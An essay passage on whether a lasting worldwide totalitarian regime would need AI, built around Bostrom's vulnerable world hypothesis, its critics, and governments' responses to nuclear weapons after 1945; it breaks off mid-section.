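# Whether Totalitarian Centralisation Needs AI

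## What it means to say that AI is not needed

Totalitarianism is a form of government in which rulers try to bring every part of their subjects' lives under state control through an official ideology, surveillance and terror. The standard cases are Hitler's Germany, which fell in war after twelve years, and Stalin's Soviet Union, which grew milder after he died and whose ruling party lost power in 1991. A small literature now examines whether a future totalitarian regime could rule much of the world for a very long time. Most recent answers focus on artificial intelligence (AI), which might watch everyone, operate the weapons and carry on a dictator's programme after the dictator's death. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024), written for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare says that most plausible routes to such a regime, and possibly all of them, involve the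 use of advanced AI.

In an older worry, AI has no special role. Dangerous inventions, war, economic scale or the decay of democracies might drive governments toward mass surveillance and world government, and police, informers and paper files might be enough to sustain them. Whether AI is needed affects which remedies would work. Clare puts AI governance first among his remedies because he thinks nearly every route to lasting totalitarian rule depends on AI. If some routes do not, even excellent AI laws would leave them open, and closing them would take other work, such as designing international institutions. If such rule is impossible without AI, controlling that one family of technologies would do much to prevent it.

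### Centralisation and totalitarian rule

Centralisation is the movement of decisions and coercive power from many people or institutions to a few, and it need not be oppressive. It can happen inside a state, when the capital takes over decisions the provinces used to make, or above states, when governments hand powers to a common authority.

Totalitarian rule is harder to pin down. The word comes from Fascist Italy, where Mussolini summed up the idea as "everything in the State, nothing outside of the State, nothing against the State". As Brooker, in *Non-Democratic Regimes*, recounts, Western political scientists took the term up in the 1950s and applied it to communist regimes as well as fascist ones. The best-known definition is the one that Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski gave in *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956). They described a syndrome of six features that support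 one another:

- an official ideology;
- a single party, usually under one leader;
- a police force that uses terror;
- a monopoly of communications;
- a monopoly of weapons;
- a centrally directed economy.

Friedrich and Brzezinski thought that no older autocracy had shown all six features together. They attributed this partly to modern technology, since they counted four of the six as having a technological side. Totalitarian rule has therefore relied on machines from the start, but these were the machines of the 1930s, and they worked alongside a great deal of human effort. Besides radio and newspapers, Friedrich and Brzezinski pointed to the thousands of speakers and agitators the party sent to talk to people face to face.

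Bäcker and Rak (2021) object that the list doesn't specify how to tell whether a regime has a given feature. The original cases support this objection. Friedrich and Brzezinski called Fascist Italy borderline, and fascist regimes kept a form of private ownership that communist ones abolished. This vagueness matters a lot when classifying a mild one-party state, but less here, because the danger at issue is at the extreme end of the scale.

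Hannah Arendt had defined totalitarianism much more narrowly in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). She accepted only two independent cases, Germany from 1938 and the Soviet Union after 1929, and characterised them by their aim of dominating every individual in every sphere of life and, eventually, the whole population of the earth. In her account, the secret police first destroy the regime's real opponents, then turn on people whom the ideology marks as enemies whatever they have done, and finally choose victims at random. She also thought the leader was so closely tied to the movement that any attempt to replace him would destroy it. If she was right about that, such a regime faces a serious difficulty when he dies.

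Aims also separate totalitarian rule from ordinary dictatorship. The economist Bryan Caplan observes in his 2008 chapter *The totalitarian threat* that twentieth-century totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians and needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power. The rest served to turn people with private concerns into willing servants of their rulers, and a dictator who only wants to stay in power has no reason to go that far.

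Some examples show how centralisation, dictatorship and totalitarianism differ. A democracy whose central government runs the schools, the police and the taxes for the entire country is highly centralised, but its voters can still dismiss the government. Many of the military regimes of twentieth-century Latin America were brutal to their opponents but interfered far less in everyone else's daily life, so they count as dictatorships but not as totalitarian. Stalin's Soviet Union had all six features. A world federation with its own parliament and police would be the largest act of centralisation in history, but it would not have to be totalitarian. Ilya Somin, who argues against any such body in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, warns that it could *degenerate* into totalitarianism, which implies that it might not start out that way.

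Stable totalitarianism is totalitarian rule that lasts for centuries, for millennia or without end. Stalin's regime does not qualify, because the Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after he died, as Caplan noted in a post for Econlib (2005). 80,000 Hours gives the duration as "centuries or millennia" in one place and as many millennia or perpetuity in another. The choice of duration affects whether AI is needed. A regime that has to survive three centuries needs perhaps a dozen competent successions, while one that must never end needs some way to stop its own values from drifting, which makes the case for a technological fix much stronger.

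### Emergence, domination, entrenchment

80,000 Hours divides the path to stable totalitarianism into three stages. First, a totalitarian regime has to emerge. Second, it has to dominate the world or a substantial part of it, either by force or by gaining control of a great power or a future world government. Third, it has to entrench itself by overcoming the three forces that have brought down such regimes before: rival states, resistance at home, and the succession problem (a regime's tendency to soften or collapse when its leader goes).

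Totalitarian regimes have emerged several times without AI. None has achieved domination, although about a third of the world's people lived under communist regimes in the mid-1980s. Entrenchment is the stage with the least historical precedent, since no oppressive regime has kept itself in an unchanging form for much more than a century.

The stages also help to make sense of Clare's claim that most routes, possibly all, use AI. He describes one of his four routes without mentioning AI. In it, governments strengthen international institutions to manage global risks, and totalitarian actors then take them over. However, his rough calculation of the overall risk begins with the chance that future technology, above all AI, makes entrenchment technically possible. A single yes or no to the question "is AI needed?" would not separate the rise of a totalitarian regime from its entrenchment. Someone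 can agree that a totalitarian movement could arise and even capture a world government without AI, and still believe that its rule would eventually collapse, as all earlier ones have.

### Necessary, accelerant, complement

To say that AI is not needed is to compare a world that develops advanced AI with one that is as similar as possible but never does. Let T be the outcome that a stable totalitarian regime over much of the world begins within some fixed period. P(T | AI) is the probability of T in the first world, and P(T | no AI) is its probability in the second.

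- AI is *necessary* if P(T | no AI) is zero, or so close to zero that nobody need care about the difference.
- AI is an *accelerant* if it makes T more likely by a given date but leaves the long-run probability about where it was.
- AI is a *complement* to some other cause if that cause does more harm in its presence. For a world government W, the condition is that P(T | W, AI) − P(T | no W, AI) is larger than P(T | W, no AI) − P(T | no W, no AI).

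AI could be both an accelerant and a complement. It could also be both necessary and a complement, because another cause of centralisation might have no effect without AI.

An example makes the comparison concrete. *Every number in it is invented, and chosen for easy arithmetic.* Suppose that over one century the chance that a totalitarian regime emerges is 80 percent. Its chance of going on to dominate is 5 percent if it must conquer its rivals, and 50 percent if there is a world government for it to capture. Its chance of then entrenching itself is 2 percent without AI and 20 percent with it. Multiplying the three stages gives the probability of T:

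| Invented figures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without a world government | 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.08% | 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.8% |
| With a world government | 0.8 × 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.8% | 0.8 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 8% |

In this imaginary world AI is not necessary, because the danger in the left-hand column, without AI, is not zero. AI is a complement to world government, which adds 0.72 percentage points to the danger without AI and 7.2 points with it. The figures include no special link between the two causes. The effect appears because the probabilities of the stages are multiplied, and it will appear whenever one cause makes domination more likely and another makes entrenchment more likely.

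Without AI, the danger in each row falls by nine-tenths. Proving that AI is unnecessary therefore shows little about whether AI governance is worthwhile, since governance might still remove most of the risk. It does show that governance cannot remove all of the risk, and that the remainder depends on causes that AI policy does not affect.

Whether AI is needed also depends on the period considered. Suppose the bottom row held for every century and nothing else changed. The cumulative chance of T would reach 8 percent in the first century with AI and after a little over ten centuries without it, and given enough time both would approach certainty. In this example, AI looks close to indispensable over a hundred years but only makes T happen sooner over a hundred thousand. Published estimates of the real risk cover different periods, as 80,000 Hours considers roughly the next century and Caplan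 the next thousand years. Caplan also made with-and-without comparisons for cheap genetic screening of personality and for the number of independent countries, but not for AI.

Some definitions of power concentration make AI necessary from the start. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI enables a few actors to disempower most people irreversibly. This is reasonable for researchers who are mapping the risks of AI, but it leaves open whether the same few actors could disempower most people by other means. The paper's definition of power, adapted from Max Weber, does not require AI. It defines power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist.

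### Which AI?

The column headed "without AI" is still ambiguous, because "AI" covers two very different things. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as recognising faces in camera footage or sorting intercepted messages so that an officer reads fifty instead of fifty thousand. It makes the police more productive without replacing them. Even the worldwide surveillance scheme imagined in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) uses narrow AI. Algorithms flag suspicious behaviour, and human officers in large monitoring stations decide what to do about it.

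The other kind of AI would replace the people. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that large undertakings have always required large workforces (the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak), and that leaders have had to persuade those workers that the work is at least acceptable. With enough capable AI systems, a small group might seize a government without anyone else's help. Stead and Hobbs make the same argument about keeping power. Heads of state have needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom could turn on them, and ordinary people have had some leverage because the state needed their labour, military service and compliance.

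A ruler's cooperators are the soldiers, police, officials, informants and workers whose obedience the regime depends on. Narrow AI lets a ruler manage with fewer of them, but a ruler who needs only a tenth as many police must still keep that tenth loyal and find someone to command them. AI that replaces cooperators would remove this dependence, which no earlier technology of control has come close to doing. The claim that AI is not needed therefore has two versions. The weaker version is that a regime may need narrow AI such as face recognition, but not AI that replaces soldiers and officials. The stronger version is that it needs no AI at all, because people with telephones, cameras and card indexes would be enough.

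### The argument in premises

The case for the bolder version runs as follows.

1. Some inventions can be contained only by pervasive policing and strong global governance.
2. Governments respond to dangers of that kind by centralising power.
3. Other pressures, among them war, economic scale and democratic erosion, push in the same direction.
4. People and ordinary technology are enough to run totalitarian control.
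5. People and ordinary technology are also enough to make it last.

If all this holds, a stable totalitarian regime over much of the world is possible without AI.

The chain combines claims from several authors. Bostrom offers the first premise as a hypothesis whose truth is an open question. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Radical Totalitarian Dictatorships* gives an example of the third when it suggests that totalitarianism began with the war effort of 1914–1918, in which governments took control of every area of society in order to win. A passage from Caplan's chapter, which he reproduced in an Econlib post (2008), comes closest to stating the whole argument. He describes a future in which exaggerated fears of doomsday become the rationale for world government, which then opens the way to totalitarianism. The post mentions AI only in a list of supposed horrors that do not frighten him.

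Caplan does not accept the first premise. He thinks most of the dangers are overblown and says he worries only about nuclear war. But his scenario does not depend on the dangers being real. Governments act on what they believe, so a mistaken panic could centralise power as effectively as a real threat. This makes the argument harder to refute than it looks, because a critic has to rule out centralisation through a genuine danger, through an imagined one, and through the wars and economic forces of the third premise.

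The last two premises have no such substitutes. Regimes without AI did run totalitarian states, which is direct historical evidence for the fourth premise, but none of them lasted, so we have no similar evidence for the fifth. In his 2005 post, Caplan asked whether their short life was inherent or an accident that a more careful successor could avoid.

The argument also has a gap between its third and fourth premises. The first three premises lead to centralisation, but a centralised order may be a decent federation. The fourth follows only if somebody captures the new institutions or corrupts them from within. Bostrom grants that this could happen, and that a world government controlled by a pernicious ideology might never again permit an experiment with anything better, but he does not estimate how likely it is. The possibility is enough to support the claim that AI is not necessary. The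 stronger claim, that the danger would be worth worrying about in a world without AI, requires capture to be reasonably likely, which depends on how the institutions divide power and who can remove the people at the top.

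## The vulnerable-world argument for surveillance and global governance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom argues that only pervasive policing and strong global governance can contain some inventions. He compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is an idea, discovery or invention, including ideologies and ways of organising people. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. If somebody does, they won't be able to put it back, because people cannot un-invent things.

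### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main example changes one fact of physics. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

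Szilard would want to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret further. The government could close every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would also make the same discovery independently. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might try to confiscate all glass and batteries. Bostrom imagines them enforcing the ban with on-the-spot executions, frequent police raids on homes, continuous digital monitoring and networks of well-rewarded informants. He calls this the optimistic scenario; in the pessimistic one, law and order collapse and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

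A police state of the 1930s could have taken all of these measures except the digital monitoring. The example therefore describes how a dangerous invention could lead to something close to totalitarian rule without AI.

### The hypothesis and its threshold

According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines that condition by three features:

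- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
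- Diverse motivations. Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

The word "anarchic" applies at two levels. No authority reliably restrains states, and states don't completely restrain the people inside them, which is why even well-run countries have murders.

"Devastation" means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half lasting more than a decade. With eight billion people alive, 15 percent is 1.2 billion deaths. The two world wars and the influenza pandemic of 1918 together killed less than half that share of the population. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less and mostly recovered within a few years.

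Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold well short of extinction, because the argument depends on when a disaster becomes bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance or world government. He thinks that even people who are very suspicious of surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

The vulnerable-world hypothesis predicts devastation only if technology keeps developing and the default condition persists. There are therefore four ways, in principle, to avoid it: stopping technological development, changing people's motives, policing people far better, or governing the world far better. Most of the argument consists of reasons to think the first two will not be enough.

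### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Type | Example | Source of the danger | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Preventive policing, plus global governance if any state refuses to police |
| 2a | Safe first strike | Powerful actors, usually states, gain from using a devastating weapon | Global governance |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Very many people gain from acts that each do slight damage | Global governance, with ordinary law enforcement at home in most cases |
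| 0 | Surprising strangelets | Well-meaning people cause a disaster by accident | Neither directly; more caution and research before use |

In Type 1, a more destructive technology can make the world vulnerable even if it is harder to use. Suppose five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive, so the world might not count as vulnerable. If they could instead spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom would expect civilisation to last only a few years. He points out that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and would likely have used them.

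In Type 2a the dangerous actors are states. Many nuclear strategists think the Cold War became more stable in the 1960s, when each superpower could count on enough of its missiles surviving an attack to retaliate. If some technology had made submarines easy to track, whichever side struck first might have escaped almost unharmed, and fear alone could have started a war. Better policing at home would not have helped and might have made things worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. An authority above the states could order them to disarm and inspect them, or keep its own arsenal in case one cheated.

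In a Type 2b vulnerability, the ordinary actions of many people add up to a catastrophe, with no need for a malicious actor or a superpower. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees. He suspects that half the world's people would take a collectively ruinous action to save even 1 percent of their income, perhaps less. Emissions take time to build up, so a state can punish polluters afterwards without watching everyone. The difficulty is getting enough states to adopt the rules. Intensive surveillance becomes relevant only in stranger cases, such as an invention that lets criminal organisations grow much larger than they can now.

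The Type 0 example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but experts do miscalculate. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one isotope of lithium. A Type 0 disaster is by definition one that the people responsible would have risked even with perfect coordination, so a world government could make the same mistake.

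Only Type 1 vulnerabilities lead directly to surveillance of everyone. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, one state that declines to monitor its citizens endangers all the others, so global governance would have to compel that state to police its people. Bostrom compares such a state, even an admirable one whose constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

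### One person in a million

Suppose an easy way of destroying a city becomes public knowledge. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual whom no punishment would deter. Applied to the world's population, one in a million gives

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 people.

If each of them killed 150,000 others, 1.2 billion people would die, which is the 15 percent threshold. They would not need to know one another or agree on anything.

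The one-in-a-million rate is an unmeasured estimate based on the variety of human character and a list of possible motives: ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, mental illness, or wanting to see what would happen. The result also depends on how many people have the means. If only one person in a thousand has the necessary skill, and skill is unrelated to motive, the 8,000 fall to eight. Those eight could still reach the threshold if each could start a pandemic that kills billions, but they would fall far short if each could only destroy a city.

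We can use the same numbers to estimate how effective the police would have to be. Assume all 8,000 people make one independent attempt each, and a single success would cause devastation. If the police stop 99.9 percent of attempts, eight succeed on average. At 99.99 percent, the average is 0.8, and the chance that nobody succeeds is about 45 percent. Even at 99.999 percent, the chance of disaster is roughly 8 percent. Real police forces cannot prevent all murders, and they are nowhere near this level of reliability.

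### Why milder remedies fall short

Members of the residual do not care enough about what happens to them for deterrence to stop them all, so some would be willing to use a sufficiently destructive technology even if they were certain to be caught.

Secrecy fails because of the problems Szilard faced in the story, and because among many scientists who know a secret, somebody will probably decide that publishing it does more good than harm. Controls on materials are more useful when the ingredients are rare, as fissile material is, but would do little when they are as common as glass and batteries.

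Giving up technology altogether would mean ending inventive activity almost everywhere, which Bostrom considers unrealistic and, if achieved, catastrophic in itself. He does favour abandoning particular lines of work, such as cheaper laser methods for enriching uranium, and speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. This gains time, but the extra time does not help if destruction keeps its advantage over defence indefinitely.

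Changing people's motives might make a few hostile governments more peaceable, which would help with Type 2a, but it would do surprisingly little against Type 1. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. A simple calculation gives similar figures. If the number required is equally likely to fall in each of six successive factors of ten, halving the residual shifts it by about 0.3 of a factor of ten and lowers the risk by 0.3/6, or 5 percentage points. If the range spans only three factors of ten, the reduction is 10 points.

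### Why waiting may be too late

Bostrom doubts that governments could wait until a black ball comes into view and still have enough time to act. They would have to negotiate, overcome holdouts and build institutions, and decades of effort during the Cold War brought only limited nuclear disarmament. A reliable surveillance system would also take many years to build. But the warning might be very short. For example, a leading laboratory could publish a result, and a week later a blogger could explain how anybody could use it for mass destruction. In an unfavourable case, governments would have hours or days to respond.

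They might therefore have to build the capacity in advance and leave it largely unused. This is the most politically dangerous part of the argument, because they would be building it before anyone could demonstrate the threat.

### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what intensive surveillance might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", giving its parts intentionally Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI algorithms classify the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and other details. When something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may remove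 the tag only in places with adequate sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human overseers monitor the officers.

He supposes, without working out a budget, that falling prices might bring the cost to $140 per person per year. For eight billion people, that comes to $1.12 trillion a year. He puts this at less than 1 percent of world GDP, which holds if world output exceeds $112 trillion. At that price, the system might save money by reducing spending on crime, courts and prisons.

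Without AI to sort the surveillance feeds, people would have to watch all of them, and the wage bill would be enormous. Even with AI sorting the feeds, a ruler who took over the Panopticon would need people to cooperate. Bostrom considers AI that replaces these people only in a note, where he imagines an AI police force that suppresses all resistance while robots do the work. A government might then be able to kill much of its own population without causing a revolt or ruining the economy, although he adds that it would usually have less reason to.

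Bostrom thinks it plausible that a state making full use of 2019 technology could already contain a considerable part of the Type 1 range. This would depend on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from lawful activity. Inspectors and informers might be enough against a plot that needs a team, a year and unusual equipment, but they would be almost useless against something one person can do alone in an afternoon. The claim that surveillance needs no AI is therefore fairly plausible for slow, visible dangers but weak for quick, private ones.

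Some of the alternatives are cruder. A government could require only the people on a long list of suspects to wear tags. It could also imprison anyone who, on some unreliable set of indicators, had more than a 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. At exactly 1 percent, there would be 99 innocent prisoners for every real plotter. This policy would require little beyond files and prisons. Bostrom expects that the public would strongly support a policy of roughly this severity after losing a few great cities. Without such a warning, he thinks the will to act may never appear. People could also accept one convenient form of monitoring after another until a nearly complete system exists.

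### From strong governance to totalitarian rule

Taken literally, the argument supports quite narrow powers. The police would need the power to suppress acts that almost everyone strongly condemns, and the global authority would need the power to settle disputes that would otherwise devastate civilisation. These powers would be centralised and would use some of the tools of totalitarian rule, but neither requires an official ideology, a ruling party or control over what people think.

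Global governance need not come about legitimately. Bostrom says that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a stabilising scheme on everyone else in an emergency. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites his paper beside the related open question of how little intervention in other countries would keep the world stable. Its example of such intervention is AI-enabled surveillance.

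Cameras that can detect someone assembling a bomb can also detect someone printing a leaflet. Bostrom warns that better social control could protect despots from rebellion and help impose a dominant ideology or the views of an intolerant majority on every part of life. A captured world government would be worse, because it would be a single point of failure for everyone.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two routes to a global government that match his. One country or coalition might become much more powerful than the rest of the world combined, or the major powers might agree to stronger governance in order to manage explosive technological progress. Such a government's constitution could last an extremely long time, partly because the government would have no competitors and partly because AI would help lock it in. Without AI, only the first reason would apply.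 The paper also mentions that better surveillance could expose people plotting a coup, so it might protect a decent government from capture as well as a tyrannical one from revolt.

Keeping a surveillance system on standby creates what Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". The government that builds the system may intend never to use it, but a successor might have other intentions. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in homes that the police could activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect that rule for many years, but the cameras would be very hard to remove and would be a powerful tool for anyone who later wanted to misuse them out of panic or malice.

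Bostrom proposes "structured transparency", which means designing the surveillance system so that no one person or agency can use it alone. Several independent parties would have to give permission before it operated. Each decision-maker would see only the information needed for a legitimate purpose, with names and faces removed where possible. Cryptography and machine learning might enforce some of these limits automatically. He thinks there may be no fundamental obstacle to a system that does its official job well and is also "somewhat resistant" to abuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this. Somebody might subvert the design while building it, or a flaw might appear only after years of normal operation. Even a perfect system might encourage other governments to build versions without the safeguards.

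Structured transparency protects much better against a corrupt official than against a change of regime, because it relies on the parties who give permission being independent of one another. Even if cryptography ensures that five keys are necessary, it cannot ensure that the keyholders are independent, and a movement that captured a world government would try to appoint all five.

Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is more hopeful about how surveillance could be designed. He proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would carry very strong guarantees that it suppresses catastrophic risks and leaves people at least as free as they are now. He sees plenty of room for improvement because most existing systems have little outside oversight and rarely divide the work among organisations with different motives. He is also struck that Apple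 knows far more about him than the East German Stasi knew about the median citizen, yet little harm has come of it. This comparison offers limited reassurance because Apple has no prisons and, as he grants, no power of life and death over him.

Bostrom also argues that a careful project begun in calm conditions might lower the risk of totalitarianism if it replaces a cruder one that governments would otherwise rush into during a crisis. Even if the risk did rise, he thinks it might be worth accepting for protection against Type 1 threats.

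He "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against surveillance and global governance. He gives a *pro tanto* reason for them, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh, and its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, on the grounds that they are well known. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories and having a small number of closely monitored companies synthesise DNA on request, so that their customers don't need their own machines.

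### Is the world vulnerable?

Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that his vulnerable world hypothesis is false. Nielsen contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which people are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. He treats the two as positions on a continuum. Neither is testable in the usual sense, because both concern all possible future technologies and because the danger of a technology depends on what else exists. Fire, for example, is a much smaller threat in a city with fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade. Even if a cheap invention did wipe everyone out, that would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable.

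General knowledge can still make vulnerability seem more or less plausible. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains thinly coated in oxide. Fire would be unknown there, and would seem impossible to anyone without much knowledge of chemistry. Once the inhabitants learned the chemistry, any of them might be able to start a fire that spread through the sand, using oxygen from the carbon dioxide. Nielsen has made only a few basic checks on whether this would work. Still, the example is a reply to the common reassurance that any simple catastrophic process would already have occurred naturally. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter arise by chance, but someone who understands the physics can search for the dangerous ones.

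The long record of harmless inventions is not conclusive either. If, for illustration, each invention had a one-in-a-billion chance of being a black ball, civilisation would have about a 61 percent chance of surviving its first 500 million inventions, but under a 1 percent chance of surviving the next five billion.

There is better evidence against the idea that individuals are steadily becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post on an early version of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs or computer hacking. He later added a remark by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons through history. The index rises very steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar,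 and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do.

This counts against a gradual slide into Type 1 vulnerability, but less against a sudden jump, which is what the urn is meant to represent. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who was experienced with weapons and had taught physics and chemistry, was sure the atomic bomb would never go off.

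Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". Lawyers advise against rewriting the law to suit an extreme case, and the same may be true of policy for the far future. A black ball and a permanent world tyranny are both extreme and unlikely scenarios, but the first favours more governance and the second favours less. Nobody has a good way of weighing one against the other, and a paper that examines the first in detail but assumes readers already understand the second will tend to bias them towards more governance. Hanson does not accept that the downsides are already familiar, because he thinks anyone looking for new reasons to want more governance should also look for new reasons to want less.

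### Would central control make the world safer?

Even if the world is vulnerable, a government strong enough to prevent catastrophes may use its strength for something else. Many states subsidise fossil fuels and wasteful farming even though they have the power to stop, because the benefits go to organised groups while the costs are spread thinly over everyone else. A world government would face the same pressures, with more people to spread the costs over. It would also want the most powerful weapons for itself, to prevent any region from breaking away, and it might block harmless inventions that made other people rich enough to challenge it. If it killed 15 percent of the population for resisting, that would meet Bostrom's definition of civilisational devastation.

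Bostrom writes that under effective global governance the solution to a Type 2a vulnerability "becomes trivial". For this to be true, "effective" has to cover the will to act as well as the ability, because having the ability does not guarantee the will.

Technology might also provide remedies, such as cheap vaccines and better protective equipment, that could remove a biological vulnerability without surveillance. Faster research would bring them sooner. But a vaccine has to reach most of the world in time, while an attacker has to succeed only once. Another reply is that a technology counts as a Type 1 vulnerability only if devastation is extremely likely under present institutions. If an affordable vaccine would prevent the devastation, the pathogen was never a black ball, or has stopped being one.

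That reply is correct, but it makes the need for something like mass surveillance follow almost automatically from the description of a Type 1 vulnerability. The only uncertainty left is whether any real technology fits that description. The easy-nukes story cannot resolve that uncertainty, because real nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

### Mapping technologies and shrinking the residual

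In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes two further measures as additions to Bostrom's framework. He thinks the urn misleadingly depicts invention as random. Engineers develop, test and improve each technology in steps, usually from existing ones, so it should be possible to map technologies nobody has built yet, like the "tech trees" in strategy games. A good car mechanic knows how groups of parts fit together and which tend to fail, without memorising every part. With a comparable map, governments could steer research away from a black-ball technology. Ćirković accepts that the task is enormously complex, but replies that experts have often declared things impossible shortly before somebody did them.

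A map of the most dangerous inventions would also be useful to attackers. Nielsen recounts how Ted Taylor, an American weapons designer, told an interviewer that one way of making a crude bomb was too simple for him to describe. The few ingredients he did mention were enough for another physicist to work out a design. Every country with good laboratories would also have to cooperate to keep researchers out of forbidden areas, so mapping might reduce the need to watch ordinary people but would still require a good deal of international authority.

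The other proposal is to reduce the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarianism. Ćirković names the idea after Ye Wenjie, a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and later invites aliens to invade the earth. Ćirković suggests that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant fraction of the people who would like to destroy civilisation. A novel is thin evidence for this. He also cites scholars who have described the morbid side of totalitarian movements, but he doesn't estimate how large the fraction is. Bostrom's reasoning also implies that even halving the residual would reduce the Type 1 risk only slightly.

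The idea matters more in the opposite direction because, if Ćirković is right, surveillance that gradually turned totalitarian would create more of the people it was supposed to stop. In the earlier example, where the police stop 99.999 percent of attempts, doubling the residual from 8,000 to 16,000 raises the chance of disaster from about 8 to about 15 percent. To get back to 8 percent, the police would have to halve the share of attempts they miss. That would probably mean watching people more closely, which could radicalise still more of them.

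## How governments have responded to new mass dangers

The argument's second premise is that governments centralise power when they face dangers of this kind. Nobody has yet faced a true Type 1 vulnerability, but nuclear weapons, the terrorist attacks of 2001 and Covid-19 were all new, frightening and widely shared dangers. In each case, national governments soon took more power over their own people but ceded very little to international authorities. They later gave up much of the power they had taken.

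The argument depends on both kinds of centralisation, because containing a Type 1 danger would require an authority that could make every state police its people. Without such an authority to capture, a totalitarian movement would still have to conquer its rivals.

### Nuclear weapons after 1945

Soon after American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, several prominent thinkers concluded that sovereign states could not safely keep such weapons. In the *Atlantic Monthly* in November 1945, Albert Einstein proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain found a world government and commit their military strength to it. This government would control all military affairs and could intervene in countries where a minority oppressed the majority. Einstein admitted that he feared the tyranny of a world government but feared another war more.

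The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted an international authority with a monopoly on the most destructive weapons. He doubted that Stalin would accept one voluntarily, and at times in the late 1940s he argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war while only the West had the bomb. Some politicians also supported world government. In 1949 about a hundred members of the US House of Representatives sponsored a resolution to make a world federation a fundamental objective of American foreign policy, but Congress never adopted it.

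Governments never negotiated over anything so sweeping. The American proposal began with a group of advisers that David Lilienthal chaired for Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office, the group followed the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in recommending an Atomic Development Authority with a worldwide monopoly on most of the important work in atomic energy. The authority would have owned and controlled all uranium mining, processing, conversion and enrichment, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

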